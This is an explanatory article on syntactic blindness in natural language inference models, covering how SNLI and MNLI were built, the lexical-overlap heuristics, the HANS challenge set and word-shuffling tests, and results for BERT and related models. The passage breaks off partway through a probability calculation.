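# Syntactic blindness in natural language inference models: the evidence and its source in training data

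## Natural language inference and what syntax contributes to it

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the *hypothesis*, follows from another, the *premise*. A system chooses among three labels. The premise *entails* the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, and *contradicts* it if the hypothesis must be false whenever the premise is true. Otherwise, the label is *neutral*. Researchers use NLI to test language understanding, reasoning that sorting such pairs reliably requires working out what both sentences mean. Neural models trained on the standard NLI datasets score well on the accompanying test sets, but on specially built pairs many of the same models answer from the words the two sentences share and ignore who did what to whom. In this failure, called *syntactic blindness*, a model gives the same label to sentence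 pairs that differ in structure, even though the difference changes whether the hypothesis follows.

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave the people who wrote their dataset one example of each label, all three with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. |
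| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | The dogs may or may not be puppies, and there may or may not be a stick. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |

The standard is looser than logical proof, since the writers could draw on ordinary knowledge of the world. It also depends on what the sentences are assumed to refer to. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking and neutral if they don't. Always assuming a shared event has odd results, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict one about somebody's lunch. They addressed this by tying both sentences to a single photograph, so that a writer could take the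 dogs in the field and the pets on the couch to be the same animals.

### Where syntax comes in

None of the dog examples needs much grammar. Put the words of the premise in any order and a reader would probably still choose the right label each time. Other pairs are different. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, use these two sentences:

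- The lawyer saw the actor.
- The actor saw the lawyer.

The words are identical and neither sentence entails the other. What differs is the syntax, meaning the way the words combine into phrases and the roles they take on as a result. English marks the subject of a simple sentence mainly by putting it before the verb, and here the subject is the one who does the seeing. (The verb matters as well. If the buyer met the seller, then the seller very likely met the buyer, as Min and colleagues point out, so swapping subject and object does not always break an entailment.)

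A comparison of word order alone won't settle these cases either. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, set an active hypothesis against two passive premises:

- "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge."
- "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge."

In the entailment pair, the two nouns swap places between premise and hypothesis, while in the other pair they keep their order. A system that treats matching noun order as a sign of entailment therefore gets both pairs wrong. A system that relies only on which words occur has to give both pairs the same label, because the two premises contain exactly the same words. To get both right, a system has to combine the order of the nouns with the form of the verb.

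It is harder to say whether the second pair is neutral or a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues discuss a similar pair, "The actor was helped by the judge" and "The actor helped the judge." The actor may have helped in return, which points to neutral. But saying the first sentence suggests that the actor did not, and under the loose standard above that could count as a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues therefore merge neutral and contradiction into one label, *non-entailment*, and most later work on such pairs scores models the same way.

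### Three overlap heuristics

A system that labels the judge-and-actor entailment correctly may have interpreted the passive correctly, or it may only have checked that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues describe three rules of this kind, each of which often gives the right label but is not a valid way to reason.

| Heuristic | Assumption | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
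| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
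| Constituent | A premise entails every complete phrase or clause in its parse tree. | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

A parse tree is a diagram of how the words of a sentence group into phrases, and those phrases into larger ones, up to the whole sentence. Each complete group is called a constituent. In "The senator near the lawyer danced", "the lawyer" groups with "near" to form a phrase that describes the senator. The words "the lawyer danced" are therefore adjacent in the sentence but do not form a constituent.

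The three heuristics are nested. Every constituent in the premise's parse tree is an unbroken stretch of its words, so any pair that falls under the constituent heuristic also falls under the subsequence heuristic, and any pair that falls under the subsequence heuristic also falls under lexical overlap. The reverse does not hold. For example, "The lawyer near the senator danced" uses only words from the premise "The senator near the lawyer danced", but it is not an unbroken stretch of that premise. A wrong answer on a constituent pair therefore does not show which heuristic a model follows, since all three give that answer. A wrong answer on a pair that falls under lexical overlap alone cannot come from the two narrower heuristics.

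In the constituent row, "Before the actor slept" and "If the actor slept" have much the same structure, so the label depends on the meanings of "before" and "if". McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that all their constituent cases depend on specific words in this way. For example, "He knows it is raining" entails that it is raining, but "He believes it is raining" does not. A model that understood sentence structure perfectly could still fail these cases because it didn't know how "if" affects the clause after it. Pairs in which the subject and object change places are much cleaner evidence of syntactic blindness.

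In a training set, the pairs a heuristic labels correctly are its *supporting examples*, and the pairs it labels incorrectly are its *contradicting examples*. A contradicting example need not have the label *contradiction*. The pair about the lawyer and the visiting doctors contradicts the lexical overlap heuristic whether or not it is labeled neutral.

### How workers wrote SNLI and MNLI

Two English datasets supply nearly all the training data in this literature, and researchers still use both as benchmarks, as *Lost in Inference* (2024) does for large language models. Bowman and colleagues built the first, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI). About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw captions of photographs but not the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one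 definitely false. The original caption became the premise, each new one became a hypothesis, and the instruction the worker was following determined the label. This produced 570,152 pairs, split almost evenly among the labels. For about a tenth of them, four more workers labelled each pair, and the label chosen by at least three of the five people became the *gold* label. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority.

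Captions describe visible scenes in short, plain sentences, so they leave out much of English, such as talk about the past, beliefs and what people ought to do. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* to cover more of this language. It has about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training, with premises from ten kinds of text, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction. The writing task was almost the same as it had been with captions. A worker read a line and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

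In both cases, workers chose how to word the hypothesis. The instructions did not ask for sentences that reuse the premise's words in different roles, and a worker with many captions to get through has easier ways to write something false. The corpus counts in a later section address how far this biased the datasets towards the overlap heuristics.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and what a test set can hide

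Much of the evidence concerns BERT, a neural network from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) train it in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the network processes unlabelled text, about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the word pieces at random, hides most of them, and adjusts the network's parameters so that it better predicts the originals from the words on both sides. BERT also learns to predict whether one passage came directly after another. It gets no explicit training in inference at this stage.

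*Fine-tuning* starts from the parameters that pretraining produced and continues on labelled examples of one task. For NLI, the premise and the hypothesis enter as a single sequence with a separator between them and a special marker in front. At the marker's position the network computes a vector *C* of *H* numbers, which stands for the pair as a whole. The only new part is a matrix *W* with one row of *H* weights for each of the *K* labels. The probabilities of the labels are

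softmax(*CW*ᵀ),

where softmax turns the *K* scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. With three labels and the smaller version of BERT, for which *H* is 768, that makes 2,304 new weights on top of about 110 million old ones, and fine-tuning adjusts all of them.

This procedure checks only the label. If relying on word overlap and correctly analyzing the passive lead to equally confident correct answers, both have the same loss, so training gives the model no incentive to switch from one to the other.

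The test set usually can't catch the difference, because dataset designers collect all the pairs by one procedure and then divide them at random into training and test portions. In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Linzen (2020) gives an example. Many workers who are asked for a sentence that contradicts the prompt simply insert "not". The word is then associated with the label *contradiction* to about the same degree in both portions. A model that answers *contradiction* whenever "not" appears scores higher on both, even though "The man is awake" entails "The man is not sleeping."

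A cue of this sort is a *shortcut*, which predicts the label in a dataset without being a valid reason for it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so a model can classify them correctly by either shape or position. Testing the model on more images with the same arrangement would not show which rule it uses. Testing it on a star in the top left corner would, because the position rule would label that star a moon.

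Half of MNLI's test pairs come from five genres absent from the training set. This is a partial safeguard, because a model that had learned only the habits of travel guides would do worse on them. But workers wrote those hypotheses too, under much the same instructions, so their writing habits went into both halves. Testing whether a model relies on overlap requires pairs on which overlap gives the wrong answer. A test set built to expose one suspected weakness is called a *challenge set*. McCoy and colleagues built HANS, the best-known challenge set for the three heuristics. Models trained on MNLI mostly answered *entailment* on it, whatever the right label was.

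### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who read about such failures tend to conclude that the model "doesn't understand syntax". That can mean at least three things.

Syntactic blindness can mean that the model does not *represent* syntax, so that no one could work out from its internal vectors which noun is the subject. Or it can mean that the model does not *use* syntax for NLI, so that its label stays the same when a change in structure changes the right answer. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two. A model must be able to extract a feature before it can prefer to rely on it, but being able to extract it does not guarantee that preference. The paper's experiments use deliberately ambiguous training data. In one case, every positive sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and also has "the" before "a". Both rules fit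 all the labels, so a model that can detect the verb form may still rely on the position of "the".

The remaining claim is that one can get the *dataset's* labels right without syntax. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, separate this question from the other two when they ask whether the tasks in GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding benchmarks, need word order at all. They have good reason to ask, because ordinary English often doesn't need word order to show who did what. In an example from Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, the words "chef", "onion" and "chopped" suggest only one likely event in any order. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, estimate that grammatical cues such as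 word order are necessary for telling the doer from the thing acted on in at most 10–15% of naturally occurring sentences. Their estimate covers simple combinations of subject, verb and object and leaves out pronouns, so it doesn't measure how much grammar matters in a long sentence. The sentences that do need grammatical cues include descriptions of people acting on people, where the meanings of the nouns don't show which person is the doer. That is presumably why the challenge sets contain so many lawyers, actors and judges.

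However many reversible premises an NLI dataset contains, such as "The lawyer saw the actor," it requires a model to use syntax only if some hypotheses swap the roles, as in "The actor saw the lawyer."

The claims do not all imply one another. A model must represent syntax to use it, but it may represent syntax well without using it. If a dataset does not require syntax, a model can score high on it whether or not it parses the sentences. Such a dataset also doesn't fully explain why a model ignores structure, since structure was available too. Linzen compares models with people, who would be hard to persuade to ignore syntax in any language task. A full explanation must also include the model's *inductive bias*, its preference among rules that fit the training data equally well.

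Min and colleagues offer two explanations for BERT's trouble with sentence pairs like the one about the lawyer and the actor. Under the *missed connection hypothesis*, BERT extracts the relevant syntactic information but fails to use it, because few MNLI training examples indicate how syntax bears on inference. Under the *representational inadequacy hypothesis*, BERT's pretrained representations lack some of the syntactic information that the task needs. Both can be true, since BERT may have learned some aspects of syntax and not others. But they make different predictions about the effect of adding a few syntactically informative examples to the training set.

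## Challenge sets on which ignoring syntax gives the wrong answer

Several groups built challenge sets for syntactic blindness in 2018 and 2019. The leading NLI systems in those years were at first recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, and later BERT. Most of the scores below are for systems from that period.

### Same words, different order

Swapping the two things compared in a sentence can change a pair's correct label without changing its words. In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) used this to build three sets of 14,670 pairs each, with premises of the form "X is more Y than Z". In the first set, "The woman is more cheerful than the man" entails itself and contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman". The second set replaces "more" with "less" in the hypothesis, and the third adds "not". Within each set,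 the entailed and contradicted hypotheses contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order can't score above 50%.

They tested InferSent, a recurrent network that turns each sentence into a single vector. After training on SNLI, it scored 84.8% on the SNLI test set, but about 50% on the reordered and "less" comparisons and 45% on the "not" comparisons. InferSent mostly answered *entailment* when both sentences had the same words and *contradiction* when they differed by "less" or "not", regardless of noun order. Noun order had a small effect, but in the wrong direction. The premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man" entails "The man is not more cheerful than the woman" and contradicts "The woman is not more cheerful than the man", yet InferSent answered *entailment* more often for pairs of the contradictory kind, in which the nouns keep their places.

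In *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018) started from real SNLI premises rather than generating every sentence from a formula, as the sets above do. They made 971 hypotheses by swapping the subject and object of a premise. For another 1,783 pairs, they took a premise with two nouns, chose an adjective that SNLI uses with both, and added it to one noun in the premise and to the other in the hypothesis. They tested seven models that scored between 85% and 88% on ordinary SNLI pairs, and had people label a sample of 100 pairs from each set.

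| Test | Models answering *entailment* | People answering *entailment* |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 85–99.7% | 2% |
| Adjective moved to the other noun | 55–99.9% | 10% |

The model at 55% has a component that compares short phrases, which probably helped it detect which noun an adjective stood next to. It still predicted *entailment* on 85% of the swaps, where the words that matter are further apart.

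### Padded hypotheses and partial sentences

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, tested the effect of lowering word overlap. They first examined a sample of 100 MNLI pairs that a leading model had got wrong, and traced 29% of the errors to word overlap, more than to any other cause. The model had wrongly predicted *entailment* when overlap was high or *neutral* when it was very low. They then added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. This addition is always true, so the correct label doesn't change, but a smaller share of the hypothesis now comes from the premise.

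All six models tested did worse on the padded pairs. The strongest fell from 74.2% to 47.2%, and a simple bag-of-words model fell from 63.5% to 53.6%. In five of the six, false *neutral* answers rose from under two fifths of all errors to around three quarters or more. Annotators' labels matched the original ones on 91% of the padded pairs they checked, so the padding gave people little trouble.

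This is good evidence that the models were sensitive to the padding, but weaker evidence that word overlap was the reason. Naik and colleagues also added the same phrase five times to the *premise*, which does not lower the share of hypothesis words found there. The strongest model fell to 48.2% on that test, almost the same drop. Some of the decline may therefore come from strange text of any kind. Neither version tests syntax, because the padding does not change who did what to whom.

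In a small pilot study, *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, McCoy and Linzen (2018) paired premises such as "The Knights believed the story was awful" with hypotheses such as "The Knights believed the story." To reject this hypothesis, a reader has to see that "the story" is the subject of "was awful" and not the object of "believed". They assembled each premise from pieces of the MNLI training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a failure. For this example, one MNLI sentence had the Knights believing something, another had somebody believing a story, and a third contained the clause "the story was awful".

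McCoy and Linzen generated 200 pairs and kept the 88 for which at least two of three crowdworkers agreed that the example made sense and was not an entailment. Five recurrent models with different pretraining labelled between 3% and 24% of these pairs correctly. But most of the correct answers were on premises containing a negation, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance." When McCoy and Linzen deleted the negation words, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%.

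### How HANS works

The pilot covered one construction. For HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of the three heuristics, five on which the heuristic gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. A program filled each of the thirty templates 1,000 times, producing 30,000 pairs. To keep the heuristics separate, they made sure that the hypothesis is never an unbroken stretch of the premise in the lexical overlap pairs, and never a constituent of the premise in the subsequence pairs.

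One of the templates on which the subsequence heuristic fails is

The N₁ P the N₂ V. ↛ The N₂ V.

Here N₁ and N₂ are nouns, P is a preposition, V is a verb without an object, and the crossed arrow means "does not entail". If the program picks "managers", "near", "scientist" and "resigned", the premise is "The managers near the scientist resigned", and the hypothesis is its last three words, "The scientist resigned." As with the senator near the lawyer, the subsequence heuristic gives *entailment*, but the managers resigned, and the scientist may or may not have. The right label is non-entailment whatever words the program picks, so nobody has to annotate the 1,000 pairs individually.

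The heuristic succeeds on a template that puts the extra phrase after the object. For example, "The authors called the judges near the doctor" entails "The authors called the judges." A model that labels every subsequence as entailed would score 100% on this template and 0% on the one with the managers.

McCoy and colleagues controlled the vocabulary of HANS in two ways. First, they chose words so that every noun is a plausible subject of every verb and a plausible object of every verb that takes one. Otherwise, a model could reject "The book read the student" as a hypothesis for "The student read the book" just because books don't read. Second, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each of the grammatical patterns a template needs. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" would be an unfair test for a model trained only on examples in which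 "believed" takes a person as its object.

Because HANS merges *neutral* and *contradiction*, McCoy and colleagues took each model's highest-scoring label and counted either of the two as non-entailment. Adding the two probabilities first made little difference, because the models nearly always gave one label more than half of the probability. Under this procedure, a model that picked among its three labels at random would get about 67% of the non-entailment pairs and 33% of the entailment pairs right, whereas the usual chance level of 50% assumes a guess between two labels.

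### The four original models

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. DA matches words between the two sentences without information about word order. ESIM is a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions. SPINN combines words into phrases by following a parse tree supplied with the sentence. The fourth model is the smaller version of BERT. Their accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

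| Model | MNLI test set | Entailment: overlap / subsequence / constituent | Non-entailment: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA (bag of words) | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM (sequential) | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN (tree-based) | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

Nine of the twelve non-entailment scores are below 10%. A single accuracy for all of HANS would not show this. BERT's six scores average 55%, which looks like guessing, but BERT was right on almost all the entailment examples and wrong on almost all the non-entailment ones.

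DA could not have done better on the overlap pairs, because it ignores word order and so can't distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors". ESIM receives word order but scored no higher.

SPINN had the best score on the subsequence pairs, which fits its design, because "the scientist resigned" is not a unit in the parse tree it receives. But it got only 6% right, against 4% for BERT and 2% for the others, and it scored 0% on the template with the managers and the scientist. It led ESIM, the sequential model, more clearly on some constituent pairs. SPINN got 29% right when the clause followed a word like "unless" and 20% when it was one side of an "or", while ESIM got 2% and 3%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI must contain some signal against the heuristics, which SPINN's structure let it pick up. The parse achieved little by itself, however,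 since SPINN still accepted nearly every hypothesis made from the premise's words.

BERT's successes are uneven, and comparing each template with its entailed counterpart shows which of them mean something.

| Construction | A non-entailed pair | Entailed pairs right | Non-entailed pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject/object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. ↛ The artist mentioned the senators. | no counterpart | 0% |
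| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. ↛ The senators helped the managers. | 100% | 0% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. ↛ The presidents saw the tourists. | 77% | 39% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. ↛ The doctors saw the manager. | 100% | 25% |
| Clause after "if", "unless" and similar | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. ↛ The senators ran. | 100% | 50% |

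Among the overlap pairs, BERT scored best on conjunctions, at 39%, but it also rejected 23% of the conjunction pairs that *are* entailments, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" with "The secretaries saw the actors". So part of the 39% may reflect a general tendency to reject conjunction pairs. The score on prepositional phrases is lower but more impressive, because BERT did not wrongly reject the entailed pairs of that type. BERT showed no sign of distinguishing entailed from non-entailed passives, since it accepted the hypothesis whether the person in it was the helper or the one helped.

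BERT did best when a single word determines whether a clause is entailed. It accepted every clause introduced by words like "because" and rejected half of those introduced by words like "unless". But it always wrongly accepted the main clause that follows an "unless" clause, such as "The doctors resigned" from "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned."

### How people do on the same pairs

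Some HANS sentences are awkward ("The judge by the actor stopped the banker"), so people might find the task difficult. McCoy and colleagues collected judgments from Mechanical Turk workers and from three linguists unfamiliar with the project. The linguists averaged 97% accuracy. The crowdworkers averaged 76%, well below the 92% that Nangia and Bowman had earlier found for workers from the same marketplace on MNLI pairs.

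The 76% comes from the 95 workers who made no mistakes on ten very easy control pairs, such as a sentence and its plain negation. McCoy and colleagues excluded the other 105, who had spent about four seconds on each pair, compared with about nine for the workers they kept.

People misread some of these sentences in the way a subsequence heuristic predicts. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Christianson and colleagues in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic." Asked afterwards whether Jerry had played the violin, some of them said that he had. They had presumably taken "the violin" as the object of "played" and never fully revised that reading. One HANS template has premises of the same form, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived."

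The crowdworkers made errors at about the same rate on both kinds of pair, getting 75% of the entailment pairs and 77% of the non-entailment pairs right, while the models all scored above 90% on the entailment pairs and mostly below 10% on the non-entailment pairs. McCoy and colleagues infer that the overlap heuristics are unlikely to explain the human errors. That holds for the average over all thirty templates, but people could still lean towards *entailment* on sentences like the one about Jerry and lean the other way elsewhere.

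### From a low score to a cause

Scores near zero rule out guessing, because a guesser would get at least half of the non-entailment pairs right. A model that scores 0% on subject/object swaps is following some consistent rule. HANS alone can't identify that rule, however, because every hypothesis in it consists of words from its premise. A model that answered *entailment* for any short, stilted sentences unlike its training data would get the same scores.

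The worry is real because HANS pairs look very different from the training data. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) notes that the sentences in a training pair often have 20 or 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and share only one or two, whereas those in a HANS pair are shorter and share all but one or two.

The best answer comes from pairs that people wrote. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on the whole of SNLI, sorted by overlap. They measured overlap as

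|h ∩ p| / |h|,

the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. A selection of their results for BERT:

| Overlap | Entailment pairs right | Non-entailment pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 0.8 to just under 1 | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 0.4 to just under 0.6 | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Above 0 and under 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% |

The full-overlap row closely resembles the HANS result, although its pairs were not generated from templates. One pair is "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and "The young man is giving the old man a hug." If BERT favoured *entailment* in general, it would also do so in the lower rows, but there it leans away from it. Short, odd sentences therefore can't fully explain the result, and BERT's answers depend on how many words the sentences share.

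Rajaee and colleagues also argue that HANS tests a narrower weakness than people had assumed, because the strong bias towards *entailment* disappears as soon as overlap is less than complete. They are right about the bias, but the 83% in the next row shouldn't count as evidence that BERT uses syntax there. In one of their examples from that range, the premise has two men in wheelchairs and the hypothesis has two women in wheelchairs. A model can reject the hypothesis by noticing "men" and "women". When overlap is complete, the hypothesis contains no new word that could reveal the answer, so the model has to rely on how the words fit together or on which ones are missing.

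Other test sets give similar results to HANS, though their vocabulary and constructions differ. Seven other models responded in the same way to the swaps that Nie and colleagues made from photo captions. When McCoy and colleagues ran their BERT on the reordered comparisons from Dasgupta and colleagues, it labelled all the entailed pairs correctly but only 28% of the short non-entailed ones.

None of these tests can distinguish between the missed connection and representational inadequacy hypotheses, because BERT would fail the subject/object swaps under either hypothesis. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in NLI models and data, describes a method by Liu and colleagues for distinguishing such explanations by training the model further on part of the challenge set and seeing whether it learns. McCoy and colleagues did something similar with HANS-like pairs.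 A later section covers that experiment alongside others that changed the training data.

### What thirty templates can and can't cover

A score of 0% on 1,000 swaps is closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand, because the pairs differ only in which nouns and verbs fill the slots. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) found that scores on HANS vary a lot during training and between training runs, while scores on ordinary test sets stay steady. It attributed most of this instability to the similarity of examples within a set. A model that changes its answer to one swap will tend to change its answer to most of them.

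More varied examples help keep scores stable from run to run. *ConjNLI* (2020) uses a more diverse set of sentences to test inferences that depend on words like "and" and "or". Over ten runs, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 64.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

Nie and colleagues raise a deeper objection, and they aim it at their own swaps as well. Words combine in unlimited ways, and each rule-based set checks one of them. Passing such a test shows that a model can handle that rule and says little about the next one. (Failing is more informative, since anyone who understood English sentences in general would pass.) They therefore proposed a test made from ordinary SNLI and MNLI pairs. They first trained a simple classifier that knows which content words occur in each sentence and nothing about their arrangement. For a pair *x* with correct label *c\**, they defined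 a *lexically misleading score*,

max *p*(*c* | *x*) over all labels *c* ≠ *c\**,

the highest probability that this classifier gives to any wrong label. A high score means that the words alone point confidently to a wrong answer. They kept the pairs that scored at least 0.7, which left 999 from SNLI.

On those pairs, ESIM's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 55.3%, and that of a version that follows parse trees fell from 88.1% to 57.5%. Nie and colleagues estimated human accuracy by comparing one annotator's label with the gold label, and it fell from 88.3% to 80.8%. They take the tree version's lead as a sign that syntactic structure helps, but two points on a thousand pairs is weak evidence. The pairs are less artificial than those built from templates, but a wrong answer is harder to interpret. One pair requires knowing that somebody who is "not standing" may be "sitting", and a model could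 fail that without being blind to syntax.

### Disputed and merged labels

Templates label sentence pairs automatically, and readers don't always agree with the labels. The clearest cases involve reported speech. HANS counts "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" as not entailing "The lawyer saw the banker", and BERT gave that label to 22% of such pairs. Linguists call a verb *veridical* if it commits the speaker to the truth of the clause after it, as "know" does and "say" does not. *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?* (Ross and Pavlick, 2019) studied inferences of this kind, and later work credits it with describing a *veridicality bias*, which is people's tendency to judge such sentences by whether the clause seems true, whatever the verb.

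*Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) found a similar pattern in 960 inferences labelled by crowdworkers. The crowdworkers mostly followed the textbook distinction between veridical and non-veridical verbs. But when the verb was non-veridical and the clause after it would have entailed the hypothesis on its own, they tended to accept the hypothesis anyway. A model that accepts what the tourists said is therefore making a mistake that many people also make. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) still lists treating beliefs and reported speech as facts, along with over-reliance on lexical overlap, among the known failure modes of NLI models used to check whether a text supports a claim.

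This dispute affects a few of the constituent templates but not the swaps. Of the human labels that Nie and colleagues collected for the swaps, 84% were *contradiction*, 14% were *neutral* and only 2% were *entailment*. People sometimes disagreed about whether a swap was a contradiction or neutral, but hardly ever about whether it was an entailment, which is a good argument for merging *contradiction* and *neutral* into a single *non-entailment* label.

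Disagreement of this sort is common in ordinary NLI data. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) examined 500 pairs each from SNLI and MNLI, all with many human labels from the ChaosNLI dataset. In nearly half of them, it was unclear whether the two sentences referred to the same things, and annotators disagreed more on those pairs. Some recent work, including *Lost in Inference*, treats such disagreement as a sign that a pair has no single right label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes it from annotation errors, which have causes such as carelessness or misread instructions. Merging can't correct careless labels, but it removes most of the disagreement caused by uncertainty over whether "The artist mentioned the senators" describes the same occasion as its premise.

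Merging the neutral and contradiction labels did not cause the low scores. When McCoy and colleagues merged them before training, so that the models learned only two labels, BERT got 4%, 2% and 20% of the non-entailment pairs right for the three heuristics, compared with 16%, 4% and 16% when it learned all three labels. The merged label does hide whether a model treats a claim as open or as false. For example, a model that rejects "The senators ran" after "Unless the senators ran" gets full credit on HANS in either case.

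### How far the scores carry over to other models

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, who led the work on SNLI, warned against reading too much into model failures. He was especially critical of adversarially collected test sets, for which people write examples until a particular model gets them wrong. That model can score zero on such a set however good it is. Because people often disagree about labels, one could even build a set on which a careful human would score zero. This criticism largely doesn't apply to HANS, because its templates were chosen to fit three heuristics described in advance, not because one model failed on them. The linguists' score of 97% also shows that careful readers can agree with the labels.

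Another of his complaints does apply to how people use HANS. Papers often cite the failures of an older model as though they were limits of current ones. Bowman looked at ten analysis papers on pretrained models, chosen at random from a 2021 conference. Five examined only BERT, and none examined a model released after the summer of 2019. But even closely related models can differ a lot. When Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI in the same way, BERT got 29% of HANS's non-entailment pairs right and RoBERTa got 48%.

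## Tests that scramble the word order

The challenge sets above change a sentence's structure but keep it grammatical. A cruder test is to shuffle the words of ordinary dataset pairs and see whether a model's answers change. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *UnNatural Language Inference* on six models trained on normally ordered MNLI pairs. They made 100 permutations of each test pair, reordering the premise and the hypothesis separately so that no word stayed in its original position. One MNLI hypothesis, "There are boats close to bars and restaurants", became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". RoBERTa answered *entailment* for the original pair and for the version with both sentences scrambled.

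Sinha and colleagues dropped any pair containing a sentence of fewer than six words, because a five-word sentence has only 44 orders in which every word moves. This removed about a third of the MNLI pairs and more than 60% of the SNLI pairs, so their SNLI scores cover only the longer captions.

### How the scores work

For each pair *i*, they computed

*s*ᵢ = (permutations of pair *i* that receive the gold label) / 100,

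and summarized these shares in four ways:

- *Maximum acceptance* is the percentage of pairs with at least one permutation that receives the gold label.
- *Random-baseline acceptance* is the percentage of pairs for which *s*ᵢ is above 1/3, the rate expected from guessing among three labels.
- *Pᶜ* is the average *s*ᵢ over pairs that the model got right in their normal order.
- *Pᶠ* is the average *s*ᵢ over pairs that the model got wrong in their normal order but right in at least one permutation.

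An invented test with five pairs and ten permutations of each shows how these differ.

| Pair | Answer in normal order | Permutations given the gold label | *s*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| B | right | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |
| C | right | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
| D | wrong | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| E | wrong | 0 of 10 | 0 |

Ordinary accuracy is 60%, because the model got A, B and C right. Maximum acceptance is 80%, because every pair except E has at least one successful permutation. Random-baseline acceptance is 60%, because A, B and D count towards it. *Pᶜ* is the average of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, or about 67%. *Pᶠ* is 50%, based on D alone.

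### Why the headline number says little

The larger version of RoBERTa got 90.6% of MNLI pairs right in their normal order, and its maximum acceptance was 98.7%. Sinha and colleagues include the 98.7% figure in their abstract and describe permuting the words as a way to raise accuracy to that level from 90.6%. As they acknowledge, nobody could use permutation this way, because one has to know the right label to pick the permutation that produces it.

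The larger problem is that maximum acceptance doesn't measure insensitivity to word order. A program that guesses uniformly among three labels gets at least one of 100 permutations right with probability

1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰,

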